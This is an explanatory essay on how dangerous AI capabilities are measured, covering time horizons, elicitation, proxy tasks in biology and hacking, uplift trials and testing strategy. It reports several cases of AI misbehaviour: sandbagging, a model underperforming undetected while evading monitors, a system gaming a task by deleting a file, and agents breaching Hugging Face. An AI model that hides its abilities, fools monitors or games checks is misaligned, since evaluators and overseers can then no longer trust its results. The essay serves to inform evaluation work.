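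The trend inside OpenAI is easier to compare, because errors in the units matter less if they stay the same over time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without help. Fitting METR's curve to the figures for two groups of tasks gives a rough estimate of the horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
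| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. The two have grown at similar rates on METR's tasks, so the trend seems to have carried over to real research at a 50% success rate but not at 80%. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecasts predicted.

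These estimates rest on four percentages, and the 80% horizons are for tasks much shorter than those in either group. Kwa warns that even in METR's own data, 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because one curve with two adjustable numbers has to fit both easy and hard tasks. Better results on hard tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon. OpenAI's researchers may also have given agents more difficult work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

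In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the October figures, because an agent can sometimes complete such tasks even if it fails most tasks of four to eight hours. A manager deciding what to delegate needs to know the success rate for each kind of work. Within research, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of one kind and 25% of another.

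METR has also tried measuring research progress in money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5, which could complete software tasks of more than three hours about half the time, made no real improvement. The contest was already highly optimised, and METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, but success on separate software tasks didn't lead to progress on this problem.

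METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America links such results to training, since reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as it does when someone chooses a new research direction. When models fail every task of one kind, as they did with the test designs, evaluators can't locate a 50% point, so there is no trend yet to compare with the one in software.

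## What one dangerous skill shows about the whole risk

If a model fails every task in a hacking test, it seems that criminals couldn't use it to break into a company's network, and its developer may release it on that basis.

Evaluators use proxy tasks, which are safe or cheap substitutes for the dangerous task, because they can't test for the harm itself without starting an epidemic or attacking a real hospital. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that draw on the same abilities, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer adds safeguards or holds it back; otherwise, the developer assumes the model is unlikely to have the dangerous ability.

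### What success and failure establish

A success proves that the model can do that task. In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound, because the model may be able to do more.

A failure is harder to interpret. A man who fails a lock-picking test could still burgle a house through an open window or with an accomplice's key. He might even be able to pick the lock with better tools or more time. His failure rules out burglary only if every way in requires picking a lock and the test brought out the best he could do.

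The same two conditions apply to AI models. The tested skill has to be necessary on every threat pathway, meaning every sequence of steps someone could take to cause the harm. The elicitation also has to be good enough to reveal the skill if the model has it. If either condition doesn't hold, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous.

A model that passes a test of one dangerous skill may still be unable to cause the harm, because causing it may require other skills that the model lacks. To show that a model makes an attack possible, evaluators need evidence that its skills, together with whatever the attacker can supply, are enough to complete at least one pathway to the attack.

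### How much elicitation changes the result

Barnett and Thiergart give an example of poor elicitation. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain type. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each and all of them with several attempts. A developer who had stopped after the first test could have reported that the model was almost incapable of this kind of hacking.

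A model can also score low because evaluators stopped it too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, affect scores. Most of the team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. Raising the budget on FrontierMath from one million tokens to ten million improved scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual limit was already about 16 million, nearly doubling it added only 0.3 points.

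On AISI's short hacking tasks, the success rates of all ten models were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens, so their scores don't show the most these models could do. Even a score that has stopped rising may not be the best a model can do, because different software or a different way of dividing the budget might raise it. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so a test that keeps its old budget may increasingly understate what new models can do.

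How much of this matters depends on who poses the threat. A small budget may be realistic for a lone criminal, but a government could spend far more than any evaluator.

### People who misuse a model and models that act alone

Evaluators who are worried about misuse only have to find everything attackers could get a model to do, not everything it can do. They can have advantages over attackers, because a developer can give them a version without safety training and let them train it further on dangerous tasks, while the public has only monitored access. If skilled evaluators can't get the model to do something dangerous under these conditions, an amateur probably can't either.

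That argument fails if attackers can download or steal the model, since they can then modify it just as evaluators can. It is also weaker against governments, whose experts may know pathways that the evaluators never considered. Attackers also have skills of their own, so a model that can't plan an attack may still be dangerous if the person using it can.

For a model acting on its own, both conditions are much harder to establish. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model might cause harm without the tested skill, in a way no human would think of. Evaluators also need to know the limit of what the model can do by its own methods, which may be more than anyone knows how to elicit. The model might even perform badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Evaluators can try to prevent this by training the model on correct answers, but only for tasks where people know them.

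Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the test elicits the ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. If the test would reveal the skill 80% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 17%. If it would reveal the skill 20% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 44%. If the model would always deliberately hide the skill, a failure leaves the chance at 50%, because the model would fail whether or not it had the skill.

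### Written virology tests and work in a laboratory

Biology allows an unusually direct comparison between a proxy task and one closer to the real task. Developers often report scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions about practical laboratory problems. Two studies measured how much better novices did with language models released by mid-2025 than without them, a difference called uplift. One study used written tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and the other took place in a laboratory.

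The written study is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the virology questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. To get a question right, they had to pick out every correct statement from a list. They averaged 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without them. Virology experts who could use the internet but not AI averaged 22.2%.

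Across eight sets of biology tasks, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The models helped on seven of the eight sets. On the other, a virology design problem, everyone had received the key scientific paper, and people without AI did slightly better (58% against 53%). Much of the models' value on that problem may normally come from finding the right information.

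The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They had equipment and safety training but no instructions. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading language models, which Hong and colleagues had chosen partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

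Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not detectable, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, and if AI had tripled them, about 73%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without.

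There were signs of a smaller benefit. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

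The small number of finishers can't easily explain the whole contrast with the written test, where scores were more than five times as high with AI. For the core tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so a doubling remains possible but a fivefold increase looks unlikely. The comparison is rough because the two ratios measure different things in different people. Still, it would probably have been a serious mistake to assume that these models would help as much in the laboratory as on written questions.

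Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those who had them never uploaded an image for help. Novices in the written study used them poorly too, as the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them. But those novices still gained a lot, so poor use is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference.

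The trial doesn't show that AI is harmless in biology. Most of the models came out before July 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Later models may be better, and people may have learned to use them better. Trained biologists might also benefit more than novices. On the other hand, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a large benefit wouldn't have shown that a novice could complete the whole process. The laboratory tasks were still only a proxy for the overall risk, though a closer one than the written questions.

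AISI's own studies give more reason for concern. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and novices with AI succeeded at some hard laboratory tasks. Writing a plan resembles the written study more than the trial, even if someone checks the plan in a laboratory. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, which would fit all of these results.

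People now report scores on written tests more carefully. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the model Beam among the best on the Virology Capabilities Test, but describes the test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. It also notes that the result covers only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that have no images. AISI reports that models far surpass people with doctorates on its biology questions, but adds that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for providing laboratory support as good as theirs.

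A high score is still a reason for caution, because the knowledge could remove one obstacle for an attacker. A low score would offer only limited reassurance, because an attacker who already had the knowledge might want the model for something else, such as analysing data.

### Short hacking tasks and a simulated attack

In cybersecurity, evaluators can run a simulated attack from start to finish without harming anyone. AISI tests models on short tasks that each require a particular skill, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In one range, The Last Ones, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

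The best models have improved quickly on both. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level short tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance.

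AISI also calculates time horizons from its short tasks, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better on these tasks than either trend predicted. The short tasks and the range both showed unusually fast progress at about the same time, which is evidence that they measure related abilities.

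A rough calculation shows how little we could infer from such a trend about performance on the range. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the trend, a doubling every 4.7 months would have brought the best models to about 45 minutes by April 2026. With the slope METR found for software tasks, a model with that horizon would have about a 19% chance of completing a 20-hour task. Three successes in ten attempts fit this forecast, but the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so they would fit almost any forecast between those figures. AISI also allowed only 2.5 million tokens on each short task, compared with 100 million on the range.

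That difference in budget greatly affects the result. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Opus 4.6 averaged only 9.8 steps with ten million tokens. GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged 1.7 with the same budget. A forecaster would have needed to predict both how skilled a model is at each step and how well it uses a larger budget.

Two models with nearly perfect scores on short tasks could do very differently on a long attack. Suppose that a model has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps, and that one failure ends the attack. A model that completes 90% of single steps would finish only about 3% of attacks. To finish 30%, it would have to complete about 96.3% of steps, and to finish 60%, about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points on single steps would double the number of completed attacks. Real steps differ in difficulty,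 and a model can often try again, so this example is simplified.

AISI's short tasks are now too easy to separate the best models. Even with the small token budget, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the token limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. The range is also becoming too easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

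**Models with equal scores on short tasks.** The best evidence that short tasks don't measure all of a model's cyber ability comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks at all four levels of difficulty but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the range. That put it about four months behind the best models on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the range. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model.

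GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill needed for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also treats the range results as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. Even so, a developer who judged these models only by their short-task scores would have overestimated how far they could get in a complete attack.

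"Hacking ability" also combines skills that can improve at different rates. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a weakness in software. Epoch AI saw much less evidence of a leap in the ability to find weaknesses. Companies that used Mythos Preview found far more weaknesses than before, but they also had large budgets for the search. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

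### What a simulated network leaves out

AISI's ranges have no active defenders and few of the security tools that companies use. The model also starts with network access and is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access. A range is much closer to a real attack than a short task is, but a well-defended company might detect and stop the model at an early step.

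We should also read failures cautiously. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first. The following month, AISI reported that the newer version had completed the range in three of ten attempts.

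The consulting firm Booz Allen added some of the missing defences when it tested 18 models on a protected network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos reached the end. But the firm had deliberately given the models no supporting software, and the ranking no longer held once they had some. A realistic environment is therefore not enough to show that models lack a capability if they don't have the tools an attacker would use.

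### Persuasion and deception

Simulating a network is easier than simulating the people a model might deceive. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) describes the trouble his team at Anthropic had with existing narrow tests of persuasion and deception, such as persuading someone to give $20 to charity or misleading people into believing false facts. Misleading someone is easy if they know little about the subject, don't much care, or trust the model, but misleading an expert may be close to impossible. The team didn't know how much expertise a model would have to overcome in a real attack.

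Suppose a model fools 90% of bored novices and 5% of experts. An evaluator could use accurate figures to make it look highly deceptive or almost harmless, depending on which group they tested. To make a claim about a particular danger, such as a model talking a bank employee into approving a payment, the evaluator would have to recruit people whose knowledge and reasons to be suspicious are similar to the employee's.

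Duvenaud also found it hard to turn separate scores into a threshold for danger. His team considered treating a model as a hacking risk only if it reached certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering (manipulating people to get access). They couldn't defend any particular combination of levels. This is partly the problem with total scores that Messick described, but it is worse for misuse, because a human partner may have the skill the model lacks.

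Duvenaud also doubted whether the tests measured the hard part of a large attack, which might be waiting for the right moment or predicting what will look suspicious. A model could succeed at every short deception task without being able to do either. It could also fail to raise money for charity and still be patient and careful enough to deceive someone over several months. Duvenaud was reporting his team's experience, not the results of an experiment, so his account explains why narrow tests can mislead but not how often they do.

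### Testing narrow scores against complete attacks

Evaluators could settle the dispute by giving the same models both kinds of test and checking how well the narrow scores predict how far each model gets in a complete attack. They should publish their predictions before running the longer test, use the same token budgets and supporting software for every model, and include models released at about the same time. If models with equal narrow scores usually got equally far in complete attacks, evaluators could rely much more on the narrow tests. The results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro suggest that models with equal scores often wouldn't get equally far, but two models are too few to be sure.

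AISI already has some of the data. McFadyen and colleagues report results for ten models on the short tasks and for five of those on The Last Ones. Five models released over about seven months are too few to tell whether the two tests are really linked or whether scores on both rose with general progress. Each model also needs more than ten attempts at the range. If a model's true success rate were 10%, it would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time, and an evaluator might wrongly report that it couldn't complete the attack.

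A similar study in biology would be far more expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate in Hong and colleagues' trial, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as in the trial. Comparing models with high and low written scores would require a separate group for each model. Counting the intermediate steps people complete would give more information about each participant and allow a smaller trial, but researchers would then have to show that people who complete more steps are also more likely to finish.

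## How wide dangerous-capability testing should be

Laboratory trials with hundreds of people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so a developer has to choose which tests to run. Tests that cover many kinds of harm can't examine any of them closely, but thorough tests of one or two skills may miss other ways the model is dangerous.

### Four answers

One answer is to run a broad set of small tests, because nobody can list in advance everything a model might do and because models improve unevenly. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that tests of a model's ability to find software flaws cover different kinds of flaw, attack and programming language, so that a sudden improvement in one of them doesn't go unnoticed. Generalisability theory supports this, since adding areas to a test usually reveals more about a domain than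 adding questions in the same area. But a developer can run many tests only if each takes few resources, and such tests are mostly written questions and short tasks.

A developer could instead concentrate on the hardest steps of known threat pathways. If every attacker gets stuck at the same step, a model that can't help with that step adds little to the risk, however good it is at the others. Testing fewer skills also leaves more time for realistic tasks and thorough elicitation. Gekker and colleagues would prioritize abilities that remove a bottleneck, handle the most difficult part of an attack, or let an attacker work on a much larger scale. But this approach depends on the list of pathways. If evaluators have overlooked a way around the hard step, their tests could miss a model that helps attackers take it.

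*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues for trials with people, because the risk of misuse depends on what someone can do with a model that they couldn't do with ordinary tools. It proposes comparing people who have only ordinary tools, such as web search, with people who also have AI, and giving the same tasks to the AI alone. The AI-only results help show whether the people using AI contributed anything or merely passed on its answers.

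Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it. This ratio can mislead when few people succeed unaided. An AI that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 1% has a ratio of 10, while one that raises it from 40% to 80% has a ratio of only 2, even though it enables far more people to cause the harm.

They want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and they give a fivefold increase as an example. The number of people needed depends heavily on how small an increase in risk matters. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a trial needs about 50 people in each group to detect a fivefold increase with that reliability, and about 530 to detect a doubling.

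Finally, developers could use cheap benchmarks to decide when to run expensive uplift trials. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression to older models that have both benchmark scores and uplift results, then using it to predict a new model's uplift. The developer would run a trial only as a spot check or if the predicted uplift exceeded a set limit. Vaccaro and colleagues expect biology and cybersecurity to need different benchmarks. A general index would be cheaper still, because most developers already have the scores.

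An index saves more money the more closely it tracks the danger. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, scores are normally distributed, and the index correlates at 0.8 with the dangerous skill. To catch 95% of the dangerous models, a developer would have to run the costly test on about 38% of all models, and about three-quarters of those would turn out to be safe. With a correlation of 0.68, the median that Epoch AI found between benchmarks from different categories, the developer would have to test about 53%, which still avoids almost half of the costly tests. But in both cases 5% of the dangerous models would never be given the costly test, and the developer must know the correlation to correctly set the index score that triggers it.

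### From the decision to the steps that matter

A developer can combine these approaches but must decide how much of each to use. Gekker and colleagues start from the decision the tests are meant to inform. They give the example of an official who must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the next year and infrastructure in one country. If that country has no nuclear plants, evaluators can leave out attacks on them.

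The next choice is which pathways to consider. In this example, the official worries only about insiders, meaning programmers who already work for the organisations that run the infrastructure. Insiders can write ordinary code and know something about the target, so evaluators don't need to test whether the model can help with either. But they may lack the skill to get from one computer to the others on the network while still being able to run malicious code. Gekker and colleagues would test that step. They suggest treating the model as dangerous if the code it writes spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. They want experts to agree on such a threshold while the tests are being designed, because a dispute is much more harmful once the results are in.

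*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a partly built ladder. The attacker's money, skills, equipment and access are the rungs already in place, and AI may add some of the missing ones. Good laboratory advice does little for someone who has no materials, but it might be the last rung for a trained team with a laboratory. Evaluators therefore can't identify the important step until they have specified the attacker.

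What the tests have to show also depends on the decision. If the model completes even one pathway, that is enough to justify stronger safeguards, but releasing it without them requires much wider testing, unless all the pathways share a step the model can't do.

### A pathway with one weak step

Suppose a pathway has five necessary steps, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at four of them and 20% of the time at the other. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole pathway is:

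0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.13

The model's average success rate is 76%, but it completes the pathway only 13% of the time. The average can also rise while the chance of completing the pathway falls. If a new model always completes the four easier steps but completes the hardest one only 10% of the time, its average is 82% and its chance of completing the pathway is 10%.

For a model acting alone, the weak step is the most useful one to test. If its success rate rose from 20% to 30%, the chance of completing the pathway would rise from 13% to 20%, whereas raising one of the other steps from 90% to 100% would increase that chance only to 15%. The weak step also causes most of the uncertainty. If evaluators have 100 test runs and give 20 to each step, the standard error of their estimate for the whole pathway is about 6 percentage points. If they give 60 runs to the weak step and 10 to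 each of the others, it falls to about 4. However, they would first have to test every step to find the weak one.

If the attacker can do the weak step without help, the chance of completing the pathway rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%. Further tests of the weak step would not be useful, because the outcome depends only on the other four steps. A developer who tested only the weak step and reported a 20% success rate would make the model look much safer than it is when this attacker uses it.

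A second pathway can make a safeguard on the weak step less effective. Suppose an attacker who can't do the weak step can complete two other steps instead, and the model succeeds at each 70% of the time. The chance of completing this longer pathway is 0.66 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 32%. If the attacker tries the weak step first and takes the longer pathway only after failing, the overall chance of success is about 39%. A safeguard that blocked all of the model's help with the weak step would lower that chance only to 32%.

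The weak step is no longer necessary, so evaluators should test the detour and the four steps that both pathways share. A safeguard on a shared step would also be far more effective. If it reduced the model's success rate at that step from 90% to 10%, the overall chance of success would fall from 39% to about 4%.

Real steps are rarely independent. For example, a poorly defended target may make every step easier. With the original five success rates, the chance of completing the whole pathway could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how often failures at different steps occur in the same attempts. Tests of single steps can't narrow that range, so evaluators also need to run some complete attempts.

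### Choosing tasks and conditions

The tasks for each important step should cover the different forms the step can take and vary in difficulty. If all of them are as hard as the danger threshold, a model may score zero until it suddenly passes, whereas easier tasks show that it is getting close. Gekker and colleagues recommend some overlap between tasks, so that one lucky or unlucky result doesn't decide the outcome.

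A larger collection of tasks is not necessarily better. Evaluators have often used problems from CSAW, a hacking competition for human teams, but some have little to do with security, such as one that is mainly about finding a path through a maze. Tasks can also have loopholes. Gekker and colleagues describe a system that had to reproduce the contents of a file. It deleted the file and submitted an empty answer, which earned a nearly perfect score.

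The right scoring method depends on the threat. For a model acting alone, evaluators need to know how often it completes the whole task. For a model that helps a person, Gekker and colleagues think scores on sub-tasks are more suitable, because an attacker may need help with only one of them. They describe averaging these scores, but the five-step example is a reason to report each one separately.

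Testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities with the methods an attacker could use, including further training if people can download the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this with its open-weight gpt-oss models, training them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third area it tracks, because the models were not close to the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to get them there. The models answered long written questions about biology very well but fell far short of experts on some other biology tasks, so testing with only one type of question would have been misleading even within biology.

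Evaluators also have to choose whether to test a model answering questions, an agent with tools, a group of agents, or a person using the model. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents acting together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, and tests of a single agent do not measure what such a group can do. For example, one agent completes the five-step pathway 13% of the time. If five agents work separately and their successes are independent, there is about a 51% chance that at least one completes it. If they share their progress, so that only one of the five has to succeed at each step, the chance is about 67%.

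A safety margin allows for what the tests may have missed. If better software could double a model's success rate before the next round of testing, a developer who considers a 10% rate dangerous should act at 5%. The margin has to be larger if the model might hide its abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was able to underperform in tests undetected when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors.

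OpenAI applied a kind of margin to Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its risk policy. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

The last task is to state what remains untested. In the infrastructure example, that includes attackers from outside the organisation, targets in other countries and anything that happens after the first year. A minister who hears only that the model stayed below the threshold may assume the result covers all of these. Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added a similar warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

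### What developers and governments test

In biology, OpenAI uses automated tests to decide when to run more thorough ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls the automated tests "scalable evaluations". Each has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates that a model may have reached a danger threshold. An internal group of senior staff reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study. If the scores stay below the fixed levels, the group may decide that no further action is necessary. OpenAI might therefore never run a deep dive on a danger that the automated tests miss, although it also plans periodic deep dives to check that those tests are working.

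The biology tests cover five stages of creating a biological threat, which OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Covering every stage sensibly guards against choosing the wrong bottleneck, particularly as different attackers will need help with different stages. OpenAI judges all the evidence together instead of using a formula, which avoids the problem with averages but makes its conclusion harder for outsiders to check.

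Anthropic has relied more on trials with people. Vaccaro and colleagues list its published results, including a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those without AI. The ratios for Sonnet 4 (1.7) and Sonnet 3.7 (1.5) were not statistically significant. However, an earlier trial of the same kind, reported in Sonnet 3.7's system card, found a significant ratio of 2.1. Anthropic did not publish the number of participants in either trial, so it is hard to tell whether the difference is due to chance. In a separate test on reconstructing a virus, the ratio was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for the later Opus 4.5.

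For some of its Gemini models, Google instead asked experts to judge the accuracy of answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody tried to use the answers. All three companies have promised to watch for models that give attackers substantial help, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the companies' methods are too different for anyone to compare the results. For example, a ratio of 2 in a planning exercise can't be converted into an expert's opinion of 50 answers.

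**Which risks to include.** OpenAI tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It tracks a risk only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021. Nuclear threats are on a separate list for further research, and persuasion is on neither list.

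The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers a different set of risks. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices align with the Code and with a California law on advanced AI, but still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

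CSIS recommends measuring the harm that a model adds to what an attacker could already do, and compares this to updated NIST guidance on the misuse of AI models. By this standard, evaluators have to list the tasks the model can complete and also describe the attacker, the bottleneck the model removes, the human help the attacker still needs, and the physical obstacles that remain. This narrows the tests, because they can skip anything the attacker can already do, but also broadens them, because the same model needs separate assessments for a novice, a criminal group and a government.

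OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested its Astra model before rating it Critical in cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark on turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In longer tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

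These tests were narrow, but they were a good reason to strengthen the safeguards. A model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems without human help. Complete attacks on a browser and an operating system don't prove that Astra can do this to many systems, but a false alarm would have done much less harm than missing a real danger.

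The security company Irregular tested Astra separately with three sets of hacking tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model improved most on FrontierCyber, the set that uses real systems. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer who had run only one of the other two sets would have reported a smaller improvement.

OpenAI's approach may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

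### The costs of testing too narrowly or too broadly

If tests are too narrow, a developer may release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The mistake is permanent if people can download the model, since the developer can't take back the copies. A narrow test can also give false confidence, because people who read the result often don't know what the testers left out.

Testing too broadly has less obvious drawbacks. Gekker and colleagues warn that a large number of poor tests may be as uninformative as a single good one. More tests also produce more false alarms. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The developer could bring this back down to 5% by requiring stronger evidence before any test flags a model, but a test that used to catch a dangerous model 80% of the time would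 then catch it only about 38% of the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues would rather accept the false alarms, because overlooking a catastrophic ability is worse. That is reasonable if an alarm leads only to a more careful test, but harder to defend if it leads directly to a long delay or permanent restrictions. Safeguards also use computing power, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Gekker and colleagues add that people may stop trusting tests that lead to unnecessary restrictions, and may then ignore a real warning.

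The choice between broad and targeted testing depends partly on facts that nobody has established. Broad batteries would be worth running if dangerous abilities often appeared in areas that threat experts had not listed. A developer could check this by secretly training a copy of a model in an unusual but harmless skill that stands in for a dangerous one, then seeing which set of tests detected it. The case for a few targeted tests would be stronger if separate groups of experts identified the same necessary steps and models that failed at those steps also failed in complete attempts.

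Trials with people are most valuable if a model's results on its own are a poor guide to what people achieve with it. On the written biology tests, models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the two kinds of results can differ considerably. If the difference were predictable, developers could replace many of the trials with automatic tests.

An inexpensive index would be useful if it correctly predicted the uplift from new models before anyone ran the trials. Researchers don't yet have enough data to build one. Each of Anthropic's two comparisons covers only three models, and a regression that used two benchmarks and a constant would normally fit three results perfectly, even if the benchmarks were unrelated to uplift.
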